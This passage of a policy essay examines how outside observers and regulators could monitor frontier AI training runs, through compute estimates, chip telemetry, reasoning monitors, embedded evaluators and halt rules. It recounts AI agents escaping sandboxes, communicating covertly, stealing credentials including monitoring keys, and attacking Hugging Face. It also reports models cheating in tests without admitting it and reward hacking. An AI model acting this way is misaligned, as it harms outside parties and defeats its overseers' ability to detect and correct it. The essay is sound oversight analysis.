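The chips' built-in counters could do a similar job without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report that their software worked across four generations of Nvidia chips, but that it failed more than half the time to detect training disguised in one particular way. Whoever controls the chips can also fake the readings, so the method needs counters that resist tampering. A government-owned probe avoids this problem but needs physical access to the chips. It also poses a security risk, because attackers have used similar measurements to recover models' designs and weights, as Gargiulo and Kulp note.

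Developers openly say that they train frontier models, so a power meter at a known site would mostly confirm what the government already knows. The meter would be more useful for checking whether a developer had declared all its large runs. It could not have shown that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### Total computation

Researchers commonly estimate the computation in a training run as

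C = 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens,

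C = 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If 50,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP then takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. An observer who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate the total computation. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed, since chips running at half that speed would have done half the computation.

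The amount of computation used in training shows that a large run exists, but not what the model has learned. A model with half as many parameters and twice as much data needs the same computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. Scale also would not have singled out the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because that model was comparable in scale to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

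Reinforcement learning makes total computation an even weaker guide. Suppose the trillion-parameter model makes 10 million attempts at tasks, each 100,000 tokens long. Generating those 10^12 tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 6 × 10^24. Together that is less than 7% of the computation used in pretraining, yet this stage could teach the model to look for gaps in its sandbox. Real runs vary widely, and some may be much larger. But a developer that started from an existing model could do a lot of reinforcement learning before the new computation alone reached 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order.

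Using and testing a model internally adds no training computation, even when thousands of agents are running. Total training computation can therefore help the government decide which developers to monitor, but a monitor cannot use it to decide when to raise an alarm.

### Training curves and tests of unfinished models

During pretraining, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It normally falls smoothly as computation increases, a pattern called a scaling law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests using this pattern to check what developers declare. If saved copies of a model perform much better than the declared computation should allow, the developer may have left something out. But the loss is an average over all the data, so it can keep falling smoothly while the model acquires a dangerous skill.

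In reinforcement learning, the main curve tracks the model's score. Cheating also raises the score, so the curve can mislead an observer. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a high score. An observer who saw only the curve would have thought the model was getting better at programming.

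An observer would have learned more from a count of suspicious actions. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that during one of the runs that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared data with one another without permission. A monitor could have used plots of both trends in May and June, but OpenAI made them only after the attack.

Testing saved copies is a more direct way to find dangerous abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have crossed the most serious cybersecurity threshold in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, having previously required it only for training and testing. The finding came almost four weeks before OpenAI published Astra's system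 card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

However, tests can miss things because they cover only the situations the testers thought of, and because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A model can also change between tests, so monitors would need to test more often when training is changing its behaviour quickly.

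### Proving what went into a model without handing over its weights

Most of this information comes from the developer, which could falsify it. Researchers are working on ways for a developer to prove that its reports are true while keeping the weights and data secret. These methods rely on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large file from its code.

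Shavit set out an early version in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a hash of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips, and the developer shows that its training record would have produced the weights those chips logged.
4. Governments track sales of AI chips so that nobody can train a model on hidden ones.

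Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false, a sample of k records contains at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks find a false one about 96% of the time, however many records there are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives this example for checks on a data centre's internet traffic.

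The developer and the inspectors still need somewhere to check the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on individual chips was one to five years away.

A developer may also want to prove that it did not carry out a secret run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this by accounting for all the work the developer's chips have done and showing that the total matches their capacity. Suppose a developer with 50,000 chips can account for 95% of their time. The other 5% is equivalent to 2,500 chips, which would need almost four years to repeat the 69-day run above. But they could finish the smaller reinforcement learning run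 in about three months, so the accounts would have to be much more complete to rule out a secret run of that size.

Re-running training is also technically difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with this by recomputing blocks of training inside secure hardware and accepting small numerical differences. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the values the software uses to adjust each weight. A cryptographic proof could in principle make re-running unnecessary, but the same paper says such proofs still take too much computation and are too difficult to use routinely for large models.

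Some of this technology exists on a small scale. The probe and the chip counters have worked on real hardware. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype that produces signed training records, but only for simple models that analyse tables or images. Other parts are still designs. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre and give inspectors only the hashes, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. IFP, a US think tank, wants CAISI (now CAISSI) and the industry to build test sites and eventually a data centre in which outsiders could verify all the computation. None of these projects has verified a complete frontier training run.

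Much of this research is meant for treaties between governments that distrust each other. A domestic monitor could use simpler methods if Congress let it inspect data centres and penalise false records. Even perfect verification would establish only what went into a model, so a developer could prove which data and settings it used and still have produced a model that attacks other companies.

### Watching agents at work

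Transcripts and network logs come closest to showing what a model might do to the outside world. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended a monitoring system that reads its agents' actions and reasoning. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

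OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents' transcripts takes about 20% as much computation as running the agents. A government agency could hardly afford to duplicate that work for every developer, and copying all the transcripts to its own computers would create a new target for thieves. More realistically, the monitoring software would run inside the developer's data centre, and the outside observer would see its alerts and a sample of the transcripts.

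A government body already monitors its own tests in real time. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But AISI designed and ran those tests itself, and monitoring a company's training run would be harder.

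### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning can sometimes detect a plan before the agent acts, but agents don't always write their plans down. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and found that all five cheated, often without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models identified their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum, because its monitor may have missed some.

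A setup error made one of the models' tasks impossible. The model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. Network monitoring can detect such an action even if the model writes nothing about it.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If a model earns a higher score for reasoning that looks well behaved, it may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI has a policy against scoring reasoning directly, but found that it had accidentally done so while training several released models. An outside monitor could look for this mistake by checking what each training run rewards, which is much easier than reading millions of transcripts.

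Changes in how developers build models may also make them harder to monitor. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* concerns that Astra's design could lead to agents that are harder to monitor. AISI's tests of unreleased models suggest the same. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

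A law that required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning might therefore become outdated quickly. A safer law would require a result, such as catching a certain share of the misbehaviour that outside testers plant, and let developers change their methods.

### Would monitoring have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

The behaviour behind the attack first appeared during training. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note for other agents on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. This was the first post on the improvised message board, 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had several later chances to notice the problem.

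| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July server incident were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and staff found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
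| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | None; the reasoning monitors did not cover these tests |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

Someone at OpenAI learned of each signal from May to early July without a reasoning monitor, but the work continued or soon resumed each time. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents took control of an underlying server and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If staff had followed OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, they would have paused the tests by about 12:35, before the agents took over the server or read the secrets.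 The stolen credentials are a reason to keep monitoring systems on separate machines that agents cannot reach.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents regained internet access three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and many wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI was already using reasoning monitors on many of its training runs in early July, so extending them to these tests would not have required new technology.

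But OpenAI tested the monitor on a case whose outcome it already knew. For its review of past transcripts, it had improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. A fairer test would use the monitor as it was in early July, or test the current one on incidents its designers had never seen.

The claim also leaves out how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the European think tank cep, mainly objects that finding a problem in one transcript is very different from raising useful alerts across millions. When Anthropic searched its own transcripts for signs of internet access, the first pass flagged about 2% of them. That was a broad search rather than an alarm system, but at the same rate a developer producing a million transcripts a day would have about 19,000 to check. Later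 stages of the monitor would have to reduce that to a number people could investigate.

Fortune (2026) argues that errors in the outside investigators' AI analysis undermine OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models. The comparison is only partly fair, because the investigators needed AI to explain a complicated attack, while a monitor only has to notice that something looks wrong and alert a person. An agent that uses stolen credentials on another company's servers should be fairly easy to flag.

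The monitor would probably have given OpenAI an earlier and clearer warning in July. The warning might still not have stopped the attack, because in June the company's staff traced an alert to the right test and decided to let the test run.

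## Who would watch training runs, and when they could step in

In June, only OpenAI's staff saw the alert about its agents, and they let the test continue. An outside observer might have objected, but that would have made a difference only if someone had been required to act on the objection. Proposals for outside observers range from having them read a company's reports twice a year to having them work in its offices every day, and most give them no way to stop a run.

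| Arrangement | Who employs the observer | What the observer sees | Whom the observer tells | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reports | Nobody; the developer writes the reports | What the developer chooses to include | An agency or the public | None |
| Remote data feed | A government agency | Test scores, alerts and chip readings as they arrive | The agency | Only if a law lets the agency order a stop |
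| Private auditor | A firm that the developer hires | Evidence on whether the developer's controls work | Management and the board | None, though the board can act |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside nonprofit or company | Most of what an employee sees | The developer and the public | None |
| Resident government inspector | A regulator | Anything that bears on the rules | The regulator | Through the regulator |

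### Reports and data feeds

State laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released in June 2026 with proposals for legislation, would also require regular reports on a developer's overall risks and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. The reports would come at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

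A six-monthly report may describe models that the developer has already replaced, and the developer decides what goes into it. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei conceding this about Anthropic's own documents, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The blogger thezvi (Don't Worry About the Vase) points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. He worries that any developer could write a report that meets the law and reveals little.

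METR has shown how much an outsider can add by checking such reports against internal data. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. METR later spent about 11 weeks analysing the company's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public August report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

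A remote feed would remove the delay by sending test results, alerts and chip readings from the developer's computers to a federal office during the run. No such feed exists today. Its main weakness would be a lack of context, since an official who saw a model's score jump overnight would have to ask the developer why.

Security experts would also worry about putting data from several developers in one place, since a foreign intelligence service could then steal it all by breaching one office instead of each company. The government has failed to protect sensitive data before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. But developers have security weaknesses too. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei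 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Sending only alerts and summary figures out of the developer's data centre would avoid most of this risk. A data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction, would stop an intruder from using the feed to get into the training cluster. The alerts would still be sensitive because they could reveal an unpatched gap in a sandbox to an attacker. The agency should therefore delete the technical details once the developer has fixed the problem.

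### The White House accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on auditors whom the developers hire. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the one-page text. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (how closely their behaviour matches what the developer intends) during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
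2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the process and receives the internal and external reports.

The accord therefore covers training, while California's reporting law mostly applies to training only after serious harm. But an auditor could satisfy the third layer by visiting occasionally and reading documents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine quite different things and both approve. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

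Under the December follow-up, the companies are also to announce by 31 December how they will put in place controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, Reuters reported. Each company will convene a committee of its own directors, which should meet by 31 January 2027. These committees are sometimes mistaken for a national oversight board. At the signing, Trump mentioned a separate 10-member committee on AI safety but did not name its members or say what it would do.

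An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms and barred those firms from selling many other services to companies they audit. No such board exists for AI auditing. Anthropic's planned work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, includes evaluating models and adversarial testing, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. A strict rule against auditors selling other services might make Faculty choose between helping Anthropic find weaknesses and certifying that Anthropic has dealt with them.

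There is also no agreed standard to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal by OpenAI and found that it specified limits on state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions the scheme would depend on. The accord leaves both to regular meetings of its signatories, who would write the standards for their own audits.

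### METR's desks at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators get much closer to the work. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wrote that the team could check these things "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

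Anthropic committed to this at once and announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues. The team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, which is the design of their neural networks.

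METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). These are better terms than METR's researchers had at OpenAI in August, when the company chose the dates and could remove anything non-public. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

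Such limits are usually meant to protect trade secrets, which is a legitimate concern. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR's team works under binding agreements and cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. But architecture can matter a great deal for safety. The main worry about OpenAI's Astra model was that its design might make future agents harder to monitor, which an evaluator would have trouble judging without seeing the design. A reasonable compromise would be to show the architecture to one or two evaluators who agree not to work for a rival for a year or two.

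Redactions have already limited what the public can check. They kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration in its November study, which Anthropic says was separate from the embedded team's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify but said the details could show others how to go faster. Both points are fair, and a government reviewer with access to the unredacted version could determine whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion without making those details public.

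METR's independence also has limits. Donations fund its work, but METR acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic itself chose METR. METR's critical reviews suggest that it has not held back in order to be invited again. A new evaluator with fewer donors might find it harder to criticize developers, so a public body should assign evaluators to developers and decide when they leave.

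Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too. A month later, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had since become more open. thezvi considers both companies' commitments excellent but thinks neither has delivered full employee-like access, largely because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and annoying.

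Even on the best terms, an embedded evaluator can only persuade the developer or tell the public. Publication works well against a misleading risk report, but it is far too slow to stop a swarm of agents that is hours away from breaking into another company.

### Inspectors at reactors and examiners in banks

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are in some ways a closer match for monitoring a training run, because they watch a physical process that operators can shut down.

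The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each plant. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The rules also forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors attend meetings, watch operators at work, and check equipment and maintenance records. They report to the commission, which publishes most inspection reports.

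The commission can order a reactor to shut down, but a resident inspector does not. An order is often unnecessary because the plant's licence contains technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that must work and how long the reactor may run without it. If an essential backup pump stays broken beyond the limit, the operators have to shut the reactor down, even if they think it is safe to keep running, and the inspector checks that they do. The commission and the plant's owner settled these limits when they wrote the licence, so nobody has to argue about the risk when equipment fails.

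Inspectors can still miss a serious danger, or the regulator can hesitate to act. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Workers found the hole in March 2002, although clogged filters and rust-coloured deposits had been signs of a leak for years. The commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general later found that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

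Bank supervision has the same weakness. Teams of federal examiners work full-time on the largest banks, reviewing internal records and questioning managers. They tell the bank what to fix, and their agency can impose penalties or restrict the bank's business, but most of their findings are confidential. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of complex trades while about 65 examiners from one agency were working at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the unit responsible had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months, and that the examiners had not followed up on breaches that appeared in the bank's reports to them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

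In all three cases, someone had some of the warning signs in time to act. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI, and it suggests that placing more observers inside developers will disappoint unless certain signals automatically trigger action.

However, these failures are a biased sample, because accidents that inspectors prevent rarely make the news. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, tested the effect of closer supervision. Supervisors pay more attention to the largest banks in a district, so the economists compared those banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The more closely watched banks held less risky loans and had steadier results, and they grew no more slowly. Although the economists worked for a supervisor, their finding is better evidence than a list of scandals.

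Observers who work in the same office as the people they watch may come to adopt their point of view, a problem known as capture. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Staff described a culture that was too deferential to banks and discouraged dissent, and one said they could see capture within three weeks of starting the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits an inspector's stay at one plant, normally to seven years. Seven years would be far too long in AI, where an inspector might hope for a job at the developer much sooner. One-year postings, a ban on going straight to work for the developer, and occasional visits by a second team would help.

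A resident government inspector would also have access that officials could misuse. A dishonest inspector could trade shares or pass secrets to a favoured company. The government could use early knowledge of a model's hacking skills for its own spying, or threaten to halt a training run to punish a company for an unrelated dispute. The last risk is plausible because Anthropic has already clashed with the Department of War, and that department's under secretary is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The force's leaders report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

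Secrecy makes such misuse harder to detect. In September a group of policy organisations urged Trump to publish the framework for the government's voluntary review of frontier models, objecting in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains more broadly in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch.

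This is a strong objection to giving inspectors' reports to the White House, but a weaker one to having inspectors. Their agency could be kept out of intelligence and government purchasing. It could log every record an inspector opens, and publish how many halts it orders and why. Embedded evaluators from a nonprofit would avoid much of the danger, which is one reason to let them do the daily monitoring and involve an official only when they disagree with the developer.

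### One alert at two in the morning

Suppose a developer is training agents with reinforcement learning on 50,000 chips. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, monitoring software flags several agents that appear to have found a password and used it on an outside server. This may be a break-in, or the server may be a practice server that somebody mislabelled.

An official in Washington could not judge this quickly enough. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of an important server less than six hours after the first alert. The developer's staff therefore have to make the first decision, but the observer should receive the same alert at the same time, so that nobody can quietly dismiss it. If Congress gave an agency the power to order a halt, the decisions could work as follows.

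| Time since the alert | Who decides | Standard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | The engineer on duty | Can the engineer show that the alert is false? | If not, cut the affected agents' network access |
| Up to 4 hours | The developer's head of security, with the observer present | Is there still a credible explanation involving a break-in? | Pause the affected tasks while the rest of the run continues |
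| Up to 72 hours | A federal duty officer, if the observer and the developer disagree | Are there specific grounds to expect harm outside the sandbox? | Hold the whole run at its last saved copy |
| After 72 hours | A review panel independent of the duty officer | Does the evidence show that resuming would be unsafe? | End the hold or set conditions for resuming |

The first step follows OpenAI's new 30-minute rule and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Later steps require more evidence because they cost more. If each chip costs $3 an hour, idling the whole cluster costs $150,000 an hour, or about $25 million a week. Pausing a tenth of it for an hour costs $15,000. Ten false alarms of that size every week would cost a developer only 0.6% of its computing budget.

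A simple rule is to pause when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the alert is real, L is the harm that a pause would prevent, and c is the cost of the pause. If the harm would be $100 million, a one-hour pause of the whole cluster is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 0.15% chance of being real. A one-week pause needs a chance above 25%. Investigators can use the cheap hour to find out whether the expensive week is justified.

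The rule doesn't work when people disagree about how bad the harm could be. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If L is $200 billion, a one-in-8,000 chance would justify a week's halt, and a large developer might never finish a run. A sceptic who thinks the worst realistic outcome is another Hugging Face incident would almost never approve a halt. For long holds, the law should require specific evidence, such as stolen credentials or tampering with logs, so that a duty officer doesn't have to guess how large a catastrophe could be.

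The developer should bear the cost of short pauses caused by false alarms, as the owner of a nuclear plant does, because it can reduce false alarms by building better sandboxes and labelling its practice servers. The cost of long holds is harder to assign. Officials might hesitate, as they did at Davis-Besse, if the government had to compensate the developer for every mistaken hold, but they might order too many if it never had to pay. Compensating the developer only for holds that a review panel finds unreasonable would leave room for honest errors.

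An evaluator such as METR should not be liable for raising an alarm in good faith, because a nonprofit that faced a $25 million claim would soon stop raising alarms. When the public body decides whether to assign an evaluator again, it should still consider the evaluator's rate of false alarms and the incidents it missed. Otherwise, the safest course for an evaluator would be to object to everything.

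### Sixty to ninety days before a model helps build the next

In late November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), added a form of intervention that doesn't require an alarm. It outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. The testing and auditing principle would let a government agency block a model that fails independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The last principle would require developers to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

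The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a developer uses one model to build a better one, which then helps build the next. Each round could be faster than the last and leave less time to check the result. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. Evaluators would use that time to study the model. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the waiting period.

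Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, though safety research is exempt. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

Critics think even the longer wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would come between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier,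 and six such waits would total four and a half years. The actual delay would be shorter in each case because staff could keep working with older models while they waited.

Two of the project's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so judging models one at a time could give companies a stamp of approval while they continue dangerous work. This is a good reason not to treat the end of a waiting period as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to have no waiting period, since evaluators would learn even less without those 90 days, even if 90 days is not yet enough to settle the question.

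A waiting period would also need an observer to enforce it, who would have to check internal logs to see which model staff were using and for what. Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, because a technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. A developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a new frontier model. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capabilities on a common index that includes some private tests, which would make this evasion harder but not impossible.

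Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's draft bill seems to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. thezvi concludes that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Amodei now says he will make passing the five principles one of his top priorities, and Congress can test that by asking Anthropic to endorse a specific text.

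The most common objection to any delay is that China would catch up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that estimate is right, a 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of the lead. However, the wait would restrict only one use of a new model, and the developer could still sell the model and use it for safety research. Amodei would protect the lead by tightening chip export controls and guarding against model theft.

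The China argument is much weaker against observers themselves. Reading the alerts a developer already produces barely slows a run, and even the ten weekly false alarms in the example would waste less than 1% of its computation. A resident inspector could also insist on better security around the weights, which would make it harder for China to steal the model.

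## What the law allows now and what Congress would have to add

No current statute clearly authorizes a federal officer to pause a training run overnight. After an incident, several laws let the government demand records and testimony, but Congress wrote them for other purposes, and each covers only part of what an investigator would need.

### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reporting rule

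The broadest power is in the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president require reports, subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. On paper, those powers cover most of what the METR team lacked at OpenAI, including staff messages and the reasons for restarting the tests.

The president may use section 705 of the Defense Production Act only to administer or enforce the Act, or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must define the scope of an inquiry beforehand and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government cannot publish the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. An investigator might therefore learn why an attack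 happened but have trouble telling the public.

President Biden relied on this Act in an October 2023 executive order directing the Commerce Department to collect information from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe how they protected the run from theft, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to compel these reports.

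Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would report whether it was carrying out such a run or planned to within six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce issued a final rule.

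Under the rule, the government would have known which large runs were coming, but the process was too slow for real-time monitoring. If Commerce had sent OpenAI questions on the day of the June 2026 security alert, the answers would have been due on 27 July, two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. Section 705 also doesn't give the government power to stop a run.

No court decided whether the Act allowed the 2023 reports. The best argument that it did is that the armed forces use frontier models, so the models' reliability affects the industrial base. The argument against is that a law about production doesn't authorise general safety oversight.

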